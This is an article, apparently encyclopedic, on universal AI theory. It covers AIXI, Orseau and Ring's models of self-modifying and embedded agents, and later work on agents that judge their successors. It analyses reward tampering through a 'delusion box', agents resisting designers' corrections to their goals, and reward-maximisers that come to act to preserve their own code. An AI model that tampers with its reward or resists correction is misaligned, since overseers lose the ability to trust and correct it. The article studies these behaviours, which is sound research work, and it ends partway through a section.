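# Space-time embedded intelligence and mortal agents in universal AI research

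## AIXI and the assumption that the agent stands outside its environment

Universal AI is the mathematical study of agents with unlimited computing power. Its central model is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described at length in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI does not know which world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine can carry out that calculation, so theorists use AIXI as an upper bound on what any real agent could achieve.

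AIXI's definition puts the agent outside its environment. The agent receives signals from the environment and acts on it, but the environment cannot read or change the computation that chooses the actions. In four papers published in 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed this separation in stages, until the environment could read the agent's code, rewrite it, rewrite the agent's memory and finally run the agent itself. They call this last arrangement space-time embedded intelligence because the agent uses some of the environment's storage space and computing time. They call an agent mortal if its code can change in a way that stops it from pursuing its goal.

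### Actions, observations and the weighing of possible worlds

In the standard model of a learning agent, the agent outputs an action, *a*, at each time step, and the environment responds with an observation, *o*. The history, *h*, is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and |h| is its length.

Orseau and Ring set out their version of the model in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, the opening paper of the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks. They assume that the environment is computable, meaning that some program *q* takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations. The agent does not know which program this is, but it can rule out programs that are inconsistent with the history *h*. A program is consistent if, given the actions in *h*, it outputs exactly the observations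 in *h*, so one wrong observation rules it out permanently.

The prior, a function ρ (rho), gives every program a positive weight before any evidence comes in. ρ(h) is the total weight of all the programs still consistent with the history h. AIXI's prior gives a program q of length |q| bits the weight 2^(−|q|). Each additional bit halves the weight, so a program of 100 bits starts with 1,024 times the weight of a program of 110 bits. This preference for shorter programs is a numerical form of Occam's razor. It rests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given string.

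The agent uses the weights to predict its next observation. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. If the shorter program outputs a 0 next and the longer one a 1, the agent expects a 0 with probability 4/5. The observation then rules out one of the two programs. Ray Solomonoff developed this method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, in the 1960s, and AIXI adds actions to it.

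### The choice rule

The agent needs two more functions to prefer one future over another. The utility function, u(h), assigns each history a value between 0 and 1. The horizon function, w(t, k), is the weight an agent deciding at time *t* gives to utility at a later time *k*. These weights must add up to a finite number, since otherwise many futures would have infinite value and the agent could not rank them.

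The two 2011 papers combine these parts in a pair of equations:

vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

Here *ha* means the history *h* followed by the action *a*, and *hao* means *ha* followed by the observation *o*. In the first equation, the value of a history is its utility, weighted by the horizon function, plus the value of the best next action. In the second, the value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, each weighted by its probability ρ(o | ha). Each equation uses the other, so the calculation runs forward through every possible future, alternating between the agent's best choice and the environment's possible responses. The subscript *t* stays the same throughout the recursion because the agent judges the whole future by its current horizon weights. The agent then takes the action with the highest value.

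The recursion makes AIXI explore when exploring raises its expected reward, so curiosity doesn't have to be programmed in separately. Suppose an agent has two levers and counts only its next ten rewards. The first lever always gives 0.5. The second gives 1 every time in some of the remaining programs, which together have 30% of the weight, and 0 every time in the others. Ten pulls of the first lever yield 5, and ten pulls of the second yield 3 on average. But one pull of the second lever shows which kind of world the agent is in, and if the reward is 0, the agent can go back to the first. Trying the second lever is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (9 × 0.5) = 6.15, so the agent tries it.

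### What makes the setup dualist

Dualism is the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) compares the traditional agent framework to dualism because the agent's computation takes place separately from the environment's. The comparison covers several idealisations, each of which appears in a specific part of the mathematics.

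AIXI assumes that the agent's code never changes. The term maxₐ stands for every later decision, and as Orseau and Ring point out, the rule presupposes that the same agent will make all of them. In the lever example, the trial is worth 6.15 only because the agent assumes it will still be there afterwards, with its choice rule intact, to switch back. If the second lever also damaged the agent's program so that it pulled that lever forever, the trial would be worth 3 and the agent should not try it. The equations can imitate such damage by including a world in which the agent's actions have no effect from some point on, but they cannot express that the agent making the choices has become a different agent.

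The framework also assumes that the agent's memory is perfect, so the *h* it calculates from is what really happened. Orseau and Ring write in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) that earlier models let the agent interact with its environment only through an "unbreachable interface", and that unlimited resources allow it to keep a complete record of the interaction.

Computation costs nothing. The clock of the model moves on only when the agent has produced an action, so the environment waits, however long the calculation takes. In the real world nothing waits. Orseau and Ring observe that an actual machine built to AIXI's specification would compute for ever and never act. (Stuart Russell's earlier theory of bounded optimality does limit the agent's computation, but it too keeps agent and environment separate.)

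The agent cannot die. Every branch of the recursion leads to another choice by the same agent, and the agent's resources do not depend on those of the environment. The practical worry in the 2012 paper is that such an agent may behave very riskily, because it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its computing device or memory.

A dualist agent can still foresee physical danger. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau explained that the agent's body, including its sensors and effectors, can belong to the environment even when its "brain" does not. Such an agent can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its body, leaving it unable to act or to receive information or reward. An agent that maximises reward will therefore choose actions that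 avoid this outcome.

Orseau also told Muehlhauser that the traditional framework is safe to use only if the skull and brain, or the robot's equivalents, are unbreakable, do not age, and are unaffected by drugs, alcohol, heat, acceleration and magnetic fields. If any one of these conditions fails, the agent may compute differently from how it assumed it would, and so choose differently. He thinks the problem is worse for software than for people, because source code is easier to tamper with than a brain, and he expects future AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to crack and modify them. He said that people who work with robots already know the world is not dualist, but that, to his and Ring's knowledge, nobody had formally treated the subject from this point of view.

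### Four agents with different utility functions

AIXI maximises reward, but the two equations do not require this. With a different utility function, they define an agent with a different aim. The papers use four such agents to find out which conclusions depend on the aim.

The reinforcement-learning agent treats one part of each observation as a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility is the latest reward. Its horizon function gives full weight to steps up to *m* ahead and none to later ones. This agent is AIXI when its prior is 2^(−|q|).

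The goal-seeking agent has its goal written into its utility function, which depends only on the observations. The utility is 1 at the step when the agent achieves the goal and 0 at every other step, and the agent can achieve the goal at most once. Its horizon function, 2^(t−k), halves the value of success for each step of delay, so the agent prefers to succeed sooner. The reinforcement-learning agent copies its utility from a reward sent by the environment, whereas the goal-seeking agent's goal is part of the agent and can be as complicated as the designer likes.

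The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever the next observation is the one to which it assigned the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. It predicts by Solomonoff induction and has the same horizon as the reinforcement-learning agent. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), estimate that such a predictor makes about −log ρ(q) errors, where *q* is the true environment and ρ(q) is its initial weight, because each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the total weight of the environments still possible. If the observations are single bits and the true environment began with a weight of 2^(−100), the agent will make at most about 100 mistakes, however long it runs.

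The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility u(h) = −ρ(h). Since ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that still fit the evidence, the agent maximizes its utility by making that total as small as possible. Like an experimenter, it therefore chooses actions whose results will contradict many programs, preferably the most probable ones. Its horizon function counts only the moment exactly *m* steps ahead, so the agent seeks the most knowledge at that moment, however little it has before then. (This utility lies outside the range from 0 to 1 that the general definition prescribes. Adding 1 fixes this, provided the weights total no more than 1, and does not change the agent's choices.) A more serious limit, which Orseau acknowledged to Muehlhauser, is that the definition works only in deterministic environments. In a noisy environment, the agent may mistake noise for information and, in Orseau's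 example, stare at a detuned television screen forever.

The prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents are close to opposites, though they sound alike. The prediction-seeking agent pulls the first lever every time because it already knows the result and will always predict it correctly. A knowledge-seeking agent that looks one step ahead pulls the second, since the result must eliminate either 30% or 70% of the remaining weight, while the first lever eliminates nothing. The reinforcement-learning agent also starts with the second lever, but for the possible payout. A goal-seeking agent that aims to see a payout of 1 must pull the second lever too, because the first never pays that much.

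Each of the four agents also has an informed version, which is given the true environment and so does no learning. To define it, Orseau and Ring replace ρ in the second equation with μ (mu), which puts all the weight on the true program, but they leave ρ in the utility functions. The informed prediction-seeker, for instance, can predict exactly what is coming but still scores points only for what Solomonoff induction would have predicted, since otherwise its score would not be comparable with the learner's. A learning agent is asymptotically optimal, in Hutter's sense, if the fraction of its choices that are mistakes by its informed version's standard shrinks towards zero.

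### Orseau, Ring and the sequence of papers

When the papers came out, Orseau had been an associate professor at AgroParisTech in Paris since 2007, and his stated aim was a practical theory of artificial general intelligence. Ring worked at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. He mainly studied continual learning, the search for a single algorithm that would let an agent keep learning and improving forever, and had written his 1994 dissertation on it at the University of Texas at Austin. He later co-founded Cogitai, a company in the same area. On his home page, Ring (2016) describes the joint work as being about the safety of "infinitely powerful AI (and not-quite-so-powerful AI)".

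All four papers appeared at the AGI conferences, a series for research on AI with general, human-level abilities. The first two opened the proceedings of the August 2011 meeting at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Together they won the $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize, which the conference gives for the strongest contribution to theory. The community was small, and that year Hutter sat on the steering committee and Ring on the programme committee. The other two papers followed at the Oxford meeting of 8 to 11 December 2012, where Orseau and Ring received a Kurzweil Award for the best idea. According to the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM, 2012), they shared the award with a paper on attention mechanisms by the institute's director, Kristinn Thórisson, and two collaborators.

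The 2011 papers mostly offer "statements" backed by "arguments", and Orseau and Ring say that proofs would have needed much more formalism and space. The memory paper has some theorems with full proofs, along with more of these looser statements. The fourth paper consists mainly of definitions.

The table below shows what each paper permits. An oracle here is an imagined device outside the environment that runs the agent's code instantly, however much computation it needs. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* reaches its final position in two steps. The first step still relies on an oracle, and the table shows the second.

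| Paper | Can the environment read the code? | Can the agent fake its inputs? | Who can rewrite the code? | Can the environment rewrite the memory? | What computes the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Modification and Mortality* (2011) | Yes | No | The agent | No | An oracle |
| *Delusion, Survival* (2011) | Yes | Yes | The agent and the environment | No | An oracle |
| *Memory Issues* (2012) | No | No | Nobody | Yes | Unlimited computation outside the environment |
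| *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) | Yes | No separate mechanism for it | The agent and the environment | Yes | The environment |

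## Agents that can rewrite their own code

AIXI's choice rule assumes that the same program will make every later decision. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, dropped this assumption and let the agent choose a new program at every step. They argued that self-modification does no harm when only the agent can see its code. When they let the environment read the code too, most of their agents became willing to give up their intelligence if the environment offered them enough in return.

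### Editable code and the oracle that runs it

Since no real machine could run an ideal agent, Orseau and Ring divided the agent into a real part and a fictional part. The real part is the code, *c*, which has a limited length (they imagined tens of kilobytes) and is stored in the world, where it can change. The fictional part is an oracle, E, which runs the code instantly. Even a short program can then define an ideal agent, since AIXI's equations fit on a page.

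At each step the oracle runs the current code on the history and outputs a pair, which Orseau and Ring call a compound action:

yₜ = ⟨aₜ, cₜ⟩ = E(cₜ₋₁, h)

At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and the program that the oracle will run at the next step. To stay unchanged, it outputs its current code again. If the code produces no valid output, the agent takes a default action and keeps its code.

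To value such a pair, the agent has to work out what its successor would choose. Its initial program picks the pair with the highest value, where

vₜ(h, ⟨a, c⟩) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + vₜ(h′, c(h′))]

Here h′ is the history *hao*, and c(h′) is the pair that the candidate program *c* would output after that history. The agent works out what the candidate would do in every possible future and adds up the utility.

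The prior, the utility function and the horizon function in this sum all belong to the present program, even if the candidate would use different ones. The present program makes the choice, and its utility function defines its goals. A candidate's goals affect the choice only through the actions they would lead to, so a candidate that rates every outcome as perfect gets no credit for its high ratings.

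In the lever example from the previous section, the agent would therefore try the uncertain second lever but refuse to install a program that pulls it forever, because installing it would cut the value of the trial from 6.15 to 3. Once a pull has shown that the second lever gives reward, the "always second" program would do as well as the original, so the agent is indifferent between them.

### The argument that self-modification does no harm

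Orseau and Ring's Statement 1 is that the self-modifying agent is optimal with respect to its own prior, utility function and horizon function. To argue for this, they suppose that a better program exists. If the permitted code length grows with the history, that program will eventually be short enough for the agent to consider. The agent will then predict that the program brings more utility, and will switch to it. It doesn't need to switch, though, because it can use an oracle to simulate the better program and copy its next action. Orseau and Ring conclude that the agent may never need to change its initial code and will not choose to reduce its own optimality.

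The claim that the agent need never change its code depends on the horizon function. The reinforcement-learning agent's window of *m* steps moves forward with it. Suppose *m* is 10, and at step 1 the agent must choose between a reward of 0.6 at step 10 and a reward of 1 at step 11. At step 0 only the first reward lies inside the window, so the agent prefers that its successor take the 0.6. At step 1 both lie inside, and the unchanged agent would take the 1. At step 0, the agent therefore does better by its current values if it installs a program that will take the 0.6. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, point out that among discounting rules that stay the same over time, only exponential discounting keeps an agent's preferences consistent. The goal-seeking agent discounts in this way, halving the value of success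 for each step of delay, so it does not have this reason to change its code.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring next give the environment the entire compound action as input, so its response can depend on the agent's new code as well as what the agent does. The value formula keeps its form, but the prior now covers environments that reward an agent for having a particular program.

They illustrate this with a famous scientist, whom you trust completely, offering you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you "as intelligent as a stone", with a small chance of going wrong. In the formal version, the agent can replace its code with a simpleton, a program that outputs action 0 at every step. In the environment q_A, the offer is genuine, so an agent that accepts receives a reward of 1 at every later step, while an agent that declines keeps receiving its usual average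 reward, r̄.

The agent doesn't know whether it is in q_A. Let ρ(Q_h) be the total weight of all environments consistent with the history, including q_A. Orseau and Ring compare the worst that could follow from accepting with the best that could follow from declining. At worst, an agent that accepts gets 1 per step in q_A and nothing anywhere else:

v(accept) ≥ m · ρ(q_A)

At best, an agent that declines gets r̄ per step in q_A and the maximum reward of 1 everywhere else:

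v(decline) ≤ m · [ρ(Q_h) − ρ(q_A)] + m · r̄ · ρ(q_A)

The agent certainly accepts if the first bound exceeds the second. Dividing by *m* and collecting the terms in ρ(q_A) gives

ρ(q_A) > ρ(Q_h) / (2 − r̄)

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since real prospects will rarely be as uneven as the two bounds. Suppose instead that in every other environment, refusing also earns r̄ and accepting earns nothing. If q_A has a share *p* of the total weight, accepting is worth *p* per step and refusing is worth r̄, so the agent accepts when *p* exceeds r̄. The table compares the two thresholds.

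| Usual average reward, r̄ | Share of weight that guarantees acceptance | Share needed if a false offer costs all later reward and declining always earns r̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Anything above 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | About 0.91 | 0.9 |

An agent that is doing poorly needs only weak evidence to accept, while one that is already doing well must be nearly certain. Orseau and Ring consider their condition easy to satisfy unless r̄ is close to 1.

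That seems too quick, because the agent can't gather evidence about the offer by waiting. Suppose two environments differ only in what happens to agents that accept, who receive the promised reward in one and nothing in the other. An agent that keeps declining sees the same observations in both, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. The evidence has to come from elsewhere. If all of the scientist's other promises have come true, for example, a world in which this one is false needs an additional rule to describe the exception, and so starts with less weight. Orseau and Ring avoid this part of the problem by assuming an agent that "understands the proposal", meaning that ρ(q_A) is already high enough.

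### How the five agents respond

Orseau and Ring adapted the offer to each agent's utility function, because a reward of 1 forever would not tempt an agent that wants something other than reward. They also added a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code. The informed version of each agent knows the true environment, and the table covers the case where the offer is genuine.

| Agent | What it gets for becoming a simpleton | Informed version | Learning version |
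|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The maximum reward at every step | Accepts | Accepts |
| Goal-seeking | Its goal, which it can reach in no other way | Accepts | Accepts, for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | Observations that are easy to predict | Accepts | Unclear |
| Knowledge-seeking | Highly complex observations | Accepts | Accepts |
| Survival | Nothing, since accepting defeats its goal | Declines | Declines |

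The learning goal-seeker tries everything else before changing its code. Each failure rules out environments in which it could have reached its goal with its code intact, until most of the remaining weight lies on environments that require the change. It accepts the change once q_A holds more than half the total weight. This is the general condition with r̄ = 0, because declining never achieves the goal in q_A. The claim is limited to "some goals" because a suitable q_A may not exist for every goal.

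If the knowledge-seeking agent declines, it receives simple observations from which it soon can learn nothing more. It can then learn much more only by finding out what happens to an agent that accepts. It therefore accepts as an experiment, provided that at least two environments with substantial weight predict different results. Once it becomes a simpleton, it can't design another experiment, but its horizon function counts only what it will know at one future moment.

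Orseau and Ring could not settle whether the learning prediction-seeker would accept the offer. It makes a limited number of errors in any environment, whether or not it accepts. It must know its environment well to recognise the offer as genuine, and by then it may predict well enough to gain little from accepting.

An agent's decision to accept the gambit depends on whether the environment can offer something worth more under the agent's utility function than the results of its own future choices. The survival agent maximises utility but declines, so *Simpleton Gambit*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, is too broad in concluding that a utility-maximising agent would accept. Orseau and Ring's impression was that sufficiently complex agents will take the gambit, and that agents with simpler behaviour are harder to pressure.

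When the offer is genuine, the agent is right, by its own utility function, to accept it. Intelligence is useful to these agents only as a means to an end, and q_A achieves that end without it. The gambit is therefore consistent with Statement 1, but it undermines the assumption that an agent that won't reduce its optimality will also stay intelligent.

### Why no standard of optimality survived

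Hutter's test of asymptotic optimality gives the learning agent and its informed version the same history, so the learner's past mistakes don't count against it later. Once the code is part of the action, an agent can pass this test by destroying itself. If the learner becomes a simpleton on the first step, the informed agent must output the same compound action to share its history, and so becomes a simpleton too. Both then output action 0 forever. The learner counts as optimal because it has disabled the informed agent, which can no longer choose better actions.

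Orseau and Ring tried a stricter standard, under which an agent that modifies itself is responsible for all the mistakes that follow. They compare this agent with an informed agent that takes the same actions but keeps its code. This leads to their Statement 2, that the reinforcement-learning agent cannot be optimal in all environments. If it always declines an offer to modify itself, it does badly wherever the offer is genuine. If it ever accepts, there is an environment in which the offer was a trick, and the agent keeps outputting 0 while the informed agent can still look for reward.

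Orseau and Ring found this standard problematic too, but left it informal and reported that they could find no consistent alternative. One difficulty is that "the same actions without the modification" has no clear meaning when the environment reads the code. The different code counts as a different action, so the environment may respond differently to the two agents, and their histories can diverge immediately.

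### What later work proved

Orseau and Ring argue informally for all six of their statements, though the algebra of the gambit is complete once q_A has enough weight. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved theorems about part of the same problem. They wanted to formalise Stephen Omohundro's claim that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it. In one of their models, the agent chooses its next policy (the rule that turns histories into actions) as part of every action, and in the other it chooses its next utility function. Utility is discounted by a constant factor γ for each step of delay.

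"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" distinguishes three kinds of value function. Its example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, one command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It sends the command, since it will then rate every position as perfect. Theorem 14 proves that switching to the constant function is optimal for any such agent.
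- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future moves as if its present policy were going to make them. It sees no difference between sending the command and not sending it, so it might ruin itself by accident. Theorem 15 proves this indifference.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and also predicts what its new policy would do. It foresees that it would stop trying to win at chess, and doesn't send the command.

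Orseau and Ring's value formula is equivalent to the realistic one, as Everitt and colleagues note, so Theorem 16 proves something close to Statement 1. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its first utility function. The proof works forward one step at a time. If a candidate policy would act worse than the first policy after some possible observation, adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping the first policy, because every observation has a positive probability in this model. An agent that has chosen optimally so far therefore won't adopt it. The guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. Tětek and colleagues object that the theorem holds only "almost surely", meaning that it can fail in histories of probability zero. This objection doesn't seem to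 apply here, because no finite sequence of observations has probability zero in the original model.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of modification and judges them by the current utility function. They also assume that observations cannot depend on self-modifications, an assumption they call mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The Simpleton Gambit falls outside the theorem because its environment reads the agent's code and rewards it for becoming a simpleton. Most of Orseau and Ring's agents accept the offer even though they meet both conditions. If the offer then turns out to be false, the simpleton acts much worse than the original program would have, which the theorem rules out when its assumption holds. The two conditions therefore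 need a third, that the environment does not respond to the agent's code.

Self-modification is harmless only as judged by the agent's first utility function, whatever that function is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal. An agent that is supposed to learn its values over time may modify itself to stop learning them. An agent that explores at random to learn about the world may also remove that behavior, since random exploration usually lowers expected utility.

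### Agents that choose imperfectly

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that always picks the best action. Tětek and colleagues kept the same model but allowed the agent a small error, ε: it may choose any option whose expected future utility is within ε of the best. They proved that the loss after *t* steps of possible self-modification can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the most that the agent could ever earn, 1/(1 − γ).

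Discounting makes the permitted loss grow over time. At the start, the agent weights a loss at step *t* by γ^(t−1), so an enormous loss in the distant future can be within the tolerance of ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the most the agent can earn is 100. The permitted loss grows tenfold about every 229 steps and reaches 100 after roughly 917 steps. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. Each of its policies hands over to the next, and all of them act well up to a certain step and take the worst action from then on, but the first policy is still within ε of optimal when it starts.

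These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every imperfect agent will decay this way. Their contrast with agents that can't self-modify holds if those agents make a fresh choice at every step, each time within ε of the best. A self-modifying agent can lose that accuracy when it replaces its program. But the contrast doesn't hold for every fixed program, since one with a built-in timer could also be within ε of optimal today and fail later.

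An agent that chooses perfectly but has imperfect knowledge does not deteriorate over time, because it never makes a change that looks worse given that knowledge. Its loss can still be large. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 2 out of 100. For an error of 0.01 per step in the agent's beliefs about its next observation, the upper bound on the loss is about 99.5, which Tětek and colleagues prove is at most twice the true worst case.

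Their agent remains dualist because it modifies itself through special actions and its environment never touches its code. They chose this partly because it is unclear what would count as self-modification without a boundary between agent and environment.

### Recent work on judging successors

Orseau and Ring's agent compares its successors with the help of an oracle. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, examined what happens without one. They consider an automatic gate, such as a test suite or a reward model, that must always finish its work and then accept or reject a proposed update. They proved that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof builds a program that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies, so that it performs well if rejected and badly if accepted. Everitt and colleagues,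 they observe, take the evaluation of outcomes as given. (Removing the limits on computation doesn't settle everything either: *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as unclear how reflective AIXI, a later and still unbounded version of AIXI, treats its own recursive improvement.)

A gate on self-modification can work perfectly if it only has to compare the scores of a finite list of proposals under a time limit. But the time limit can allow the program's abilities to decline gradually, even without a bad goal or a hostile designer. In one construction by Moser and colleagues, the first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to score. Each update makes the program fast enough to score on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve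 with unlimited time has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, found that an agent can also lose its ability to learn by modifying itself. Their agent makes any change that it can prove will immediately raise its utility on the limited data it has. For example, an agent that fits curves to data might keep moving to more flexible families of curves. Each move can improve the fit, but if flexibility grows without limit, no amount of data will guarantee good predictions on new cases. Wang and colleagues proved that enough data can guarantee good predictions if and only if the set of all predictors the agent could reach has bounded flexibility. Orseau and Ring's agent faces less of this risk because it considers the entire future within its horizon before it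 changes anything. Real systems accept updates based on benchmark results, so they are closer to the agent of Wang and colleagues.

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) objects to the idea of an agent that can modify all of itself. He argues that some part of the system must stay fixed during a change for the result to be a modified version of the same system rather than a different one. He represents updates and criteria of identity as mathematical operators, and requires that checking the criterion before or after an update give the same result. This clarifies what "the same agent" could mean, but doesn't predict what any particular agent would do. In Orseau and Ring's 2011 model, the fixed part is the oracle, the device that runs the agent's code. The agent can replace every line of that code but cannot alter the oracle.

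## Agents that can fake their own inputs, and the agent that only wants to survive

The self-modifying agents of the previous section could replace their programs but could not change their observations. In the companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave the agent control over its observations too. They argued that three of their four agents would use this control to fake success. They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and concluded that an agent with faked rewards would have nothing left to work for except keeping its code intact.

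### The delusion box

Utility functions often contain shortcuts that their designers did not foresee. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Its designers hope it will explore, but it soon discovers that it can earn just as much by turning in circles. A more capable agent might find a more direct shortcut, such as changing the signal that reports its success. The delusion box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change this signal.

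Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a box that sits between it and the agent's senses. The agent's action then has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action:

aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aₜᵉ⟩

The inner environment receives aₜᵉ and returns an observation, oₜᵉ. The box runs the program dₜ on this observation, and the agent sees only the result. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to dₜ, so it can't respond to the agent's use of the box. The agent has to learn from experience that the box exists, and P(DB) is the probability it assigns to the box existing. The agent's code is fixed for now.

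The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to replace the reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone. Ring and Orseau compare the least it could expect per step with the box to the most it could expect without it, where r̄ is its average reward when it doesn't use the box:

v(box) ≥ P(DB)

v(no box) ≤ P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB)

The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄).

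The Simpleton Gambit has the same threshold, but the agent can reach it more easily with the box. It can run the box for one step, see whether the reward changes, and switch it off again, whereas testing the gambit requires the agent to give up its code.

The Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its utility. Ring and Orseau note that this safeguard would not stop an agent from using the box. Using the box does increase utility, as the agent's own utility function defines it.

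Later work supports the basic claim. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that in some decision problems the only optimal policy is to tamper with the reward, if tampering can lead to more reward than any legitimate behavior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how a trained AI system might come to do this. Even if the system has no chance to tamper during training, it may later work out which mechanism produced its rewards and behave very differently once it can take control of that mechanism.

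### How the other three agents use the box

The goal-seeking agent judges success only by its observations, so it can reach its goal by using the delusion box to show itself the right ones. Suppose *n* observations are enough for success, and getting them from the inner environment takes *l* steps. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If the agent gives the delusion box probability P(DB), using the box is worth at least P(DB) · 2^(−n), and doing the real task is worth at most 2^(−l). So the agent uses the box when P(DB) > 2^(n−l). If the real task takes ten steps and the agent can fake it in three, any probability above 1/128 is enough.

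The prediction-seeking agent can make its observations perfectly predictable by programming the box to repeat the same observation forever. It still has to learn that it has a box, but this is easier than learning how the world works. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−100), and all the environments with a box have a combined weight of 2^(−20). The agent then makes about 20 errors before it is convinced that it has a box, compared with about 100 to learn its environment completely. By using the box, it avoids most of the remaining 80 errors.

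Both agents blind themselves by doing this, because they must replace their real observations with ones they make up. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward, so it can still see the world and reason about it. Ring and Orseau therefore find the two blinded agents more similar to human drug users than the reinforcement-learning agent is.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains very little from the box. Its utility rises when an observation rules out possible environments. An observation that the agent wrote itself can at most confirm that the box exists, so the total weight of the environments still possible can't fall below the weight of all those with a box. To reduce that weight further, the agent has to observe the inner environment. Orseau explained to Muehlhauser that the agent can't introduce new knowledge into the world, because it already knows what it would introduce.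 He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial aim that an agent can't fake.

Ring and Orseau's argument covers only the informed version of this agent, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently. It might still experiment with the box, or run a program that loses no information, such as one that swaps 0s and 1s.

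### When the environment can rewrite the code

So far, the agents had nothing to fear while they used the box. Ring and Orseau next placed the agent's code in the inner environment, although an oracle still runs it. The action now has a third part, c′ₜ, which is the code that the agent proposes for the next step. The environment returns a pair:

oₜ = ⟨o″ₜ, cₜ⟩

Here o″ₜ is what the agent sees after the box processes its input, and cₜ is the code that the oracle will run next. The environment may install the agent's proposal, ignore it or install something else. The only change to the value formula from the previous section is that the next program now comes from the observation instead of the agent's action. An agent can therefore foresee that an action may lead to a worse program making its future choices.

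The survival agent's utility is 1 when cₜ = c₀, where c₀ is its original code, and 0 otherwise. Its horizon is the same as the reinforcement-learning agent's. Knowledge is useful to it only for avoiding changes to its code, so it explores only as far as it expects to be safe.

Ring and Orseau show with a small example that the agent may stop exploring altogether. In an environment q_A, the agent has two actions. Action 1 leaves its code alone, while action 0 makes the environment delete the code for one step and restore it on the next. Once the agent considers q_A probable enough, it never tries action 0 again.

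The paper doesn't calculate how probable q_A must be for the agent to avoid action 0, but bounds like the earlier ones give a sufficient value. Suppose the agent counts the next *m* steps and q_A has a share *p* of the total weight. Always choosing action 1 is worth at least *pm*. Trying action 0 is worth at most p(m − 1) + (1 − p)m, since the agent loses one step in q_A. The agent is therefore certain to avoid action 0 when p > m/(m + 1), which is 10/11 if it looks ten steps ahead.

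This caution can become permanent. If the world behaves like q_A until the last time the agent tries action 0, and then changes so that action 0 is harmless or even useful, the agent will never find out. Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI can stop exploring for similar reasons. The survival agent has even less reason to explore, because a safe routine already gives it the highest possible utility at every step.

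### Why a reward-maximiser with a box tries to survive

Ring and Orseau's main result is that an optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an optimal survival agent. They argue for this in four steps, in a special case with two conditions. First, the agent's code can only be the original or a simpleton, a program that always takes action 0 and makes the box output 0. Second, the agent still receives the true reward as ordinary information, even though the box has replaced the reward signal.

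1. Both agents know the true environment and weight the future in the same way, so they will act alike if they assign the same utility to every history.
2. While the original code is running, the optimal agent sets the box to output a reward of 1.
3. If any other code is running, it must be the simpleton, so the reward is 0.
4. The reward is therefore 1 when the original code is in place and 0 when it isn't, which is the survival agent's utility function.

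The condition about the true reward ensures that both agents have the same information about possible dangers.

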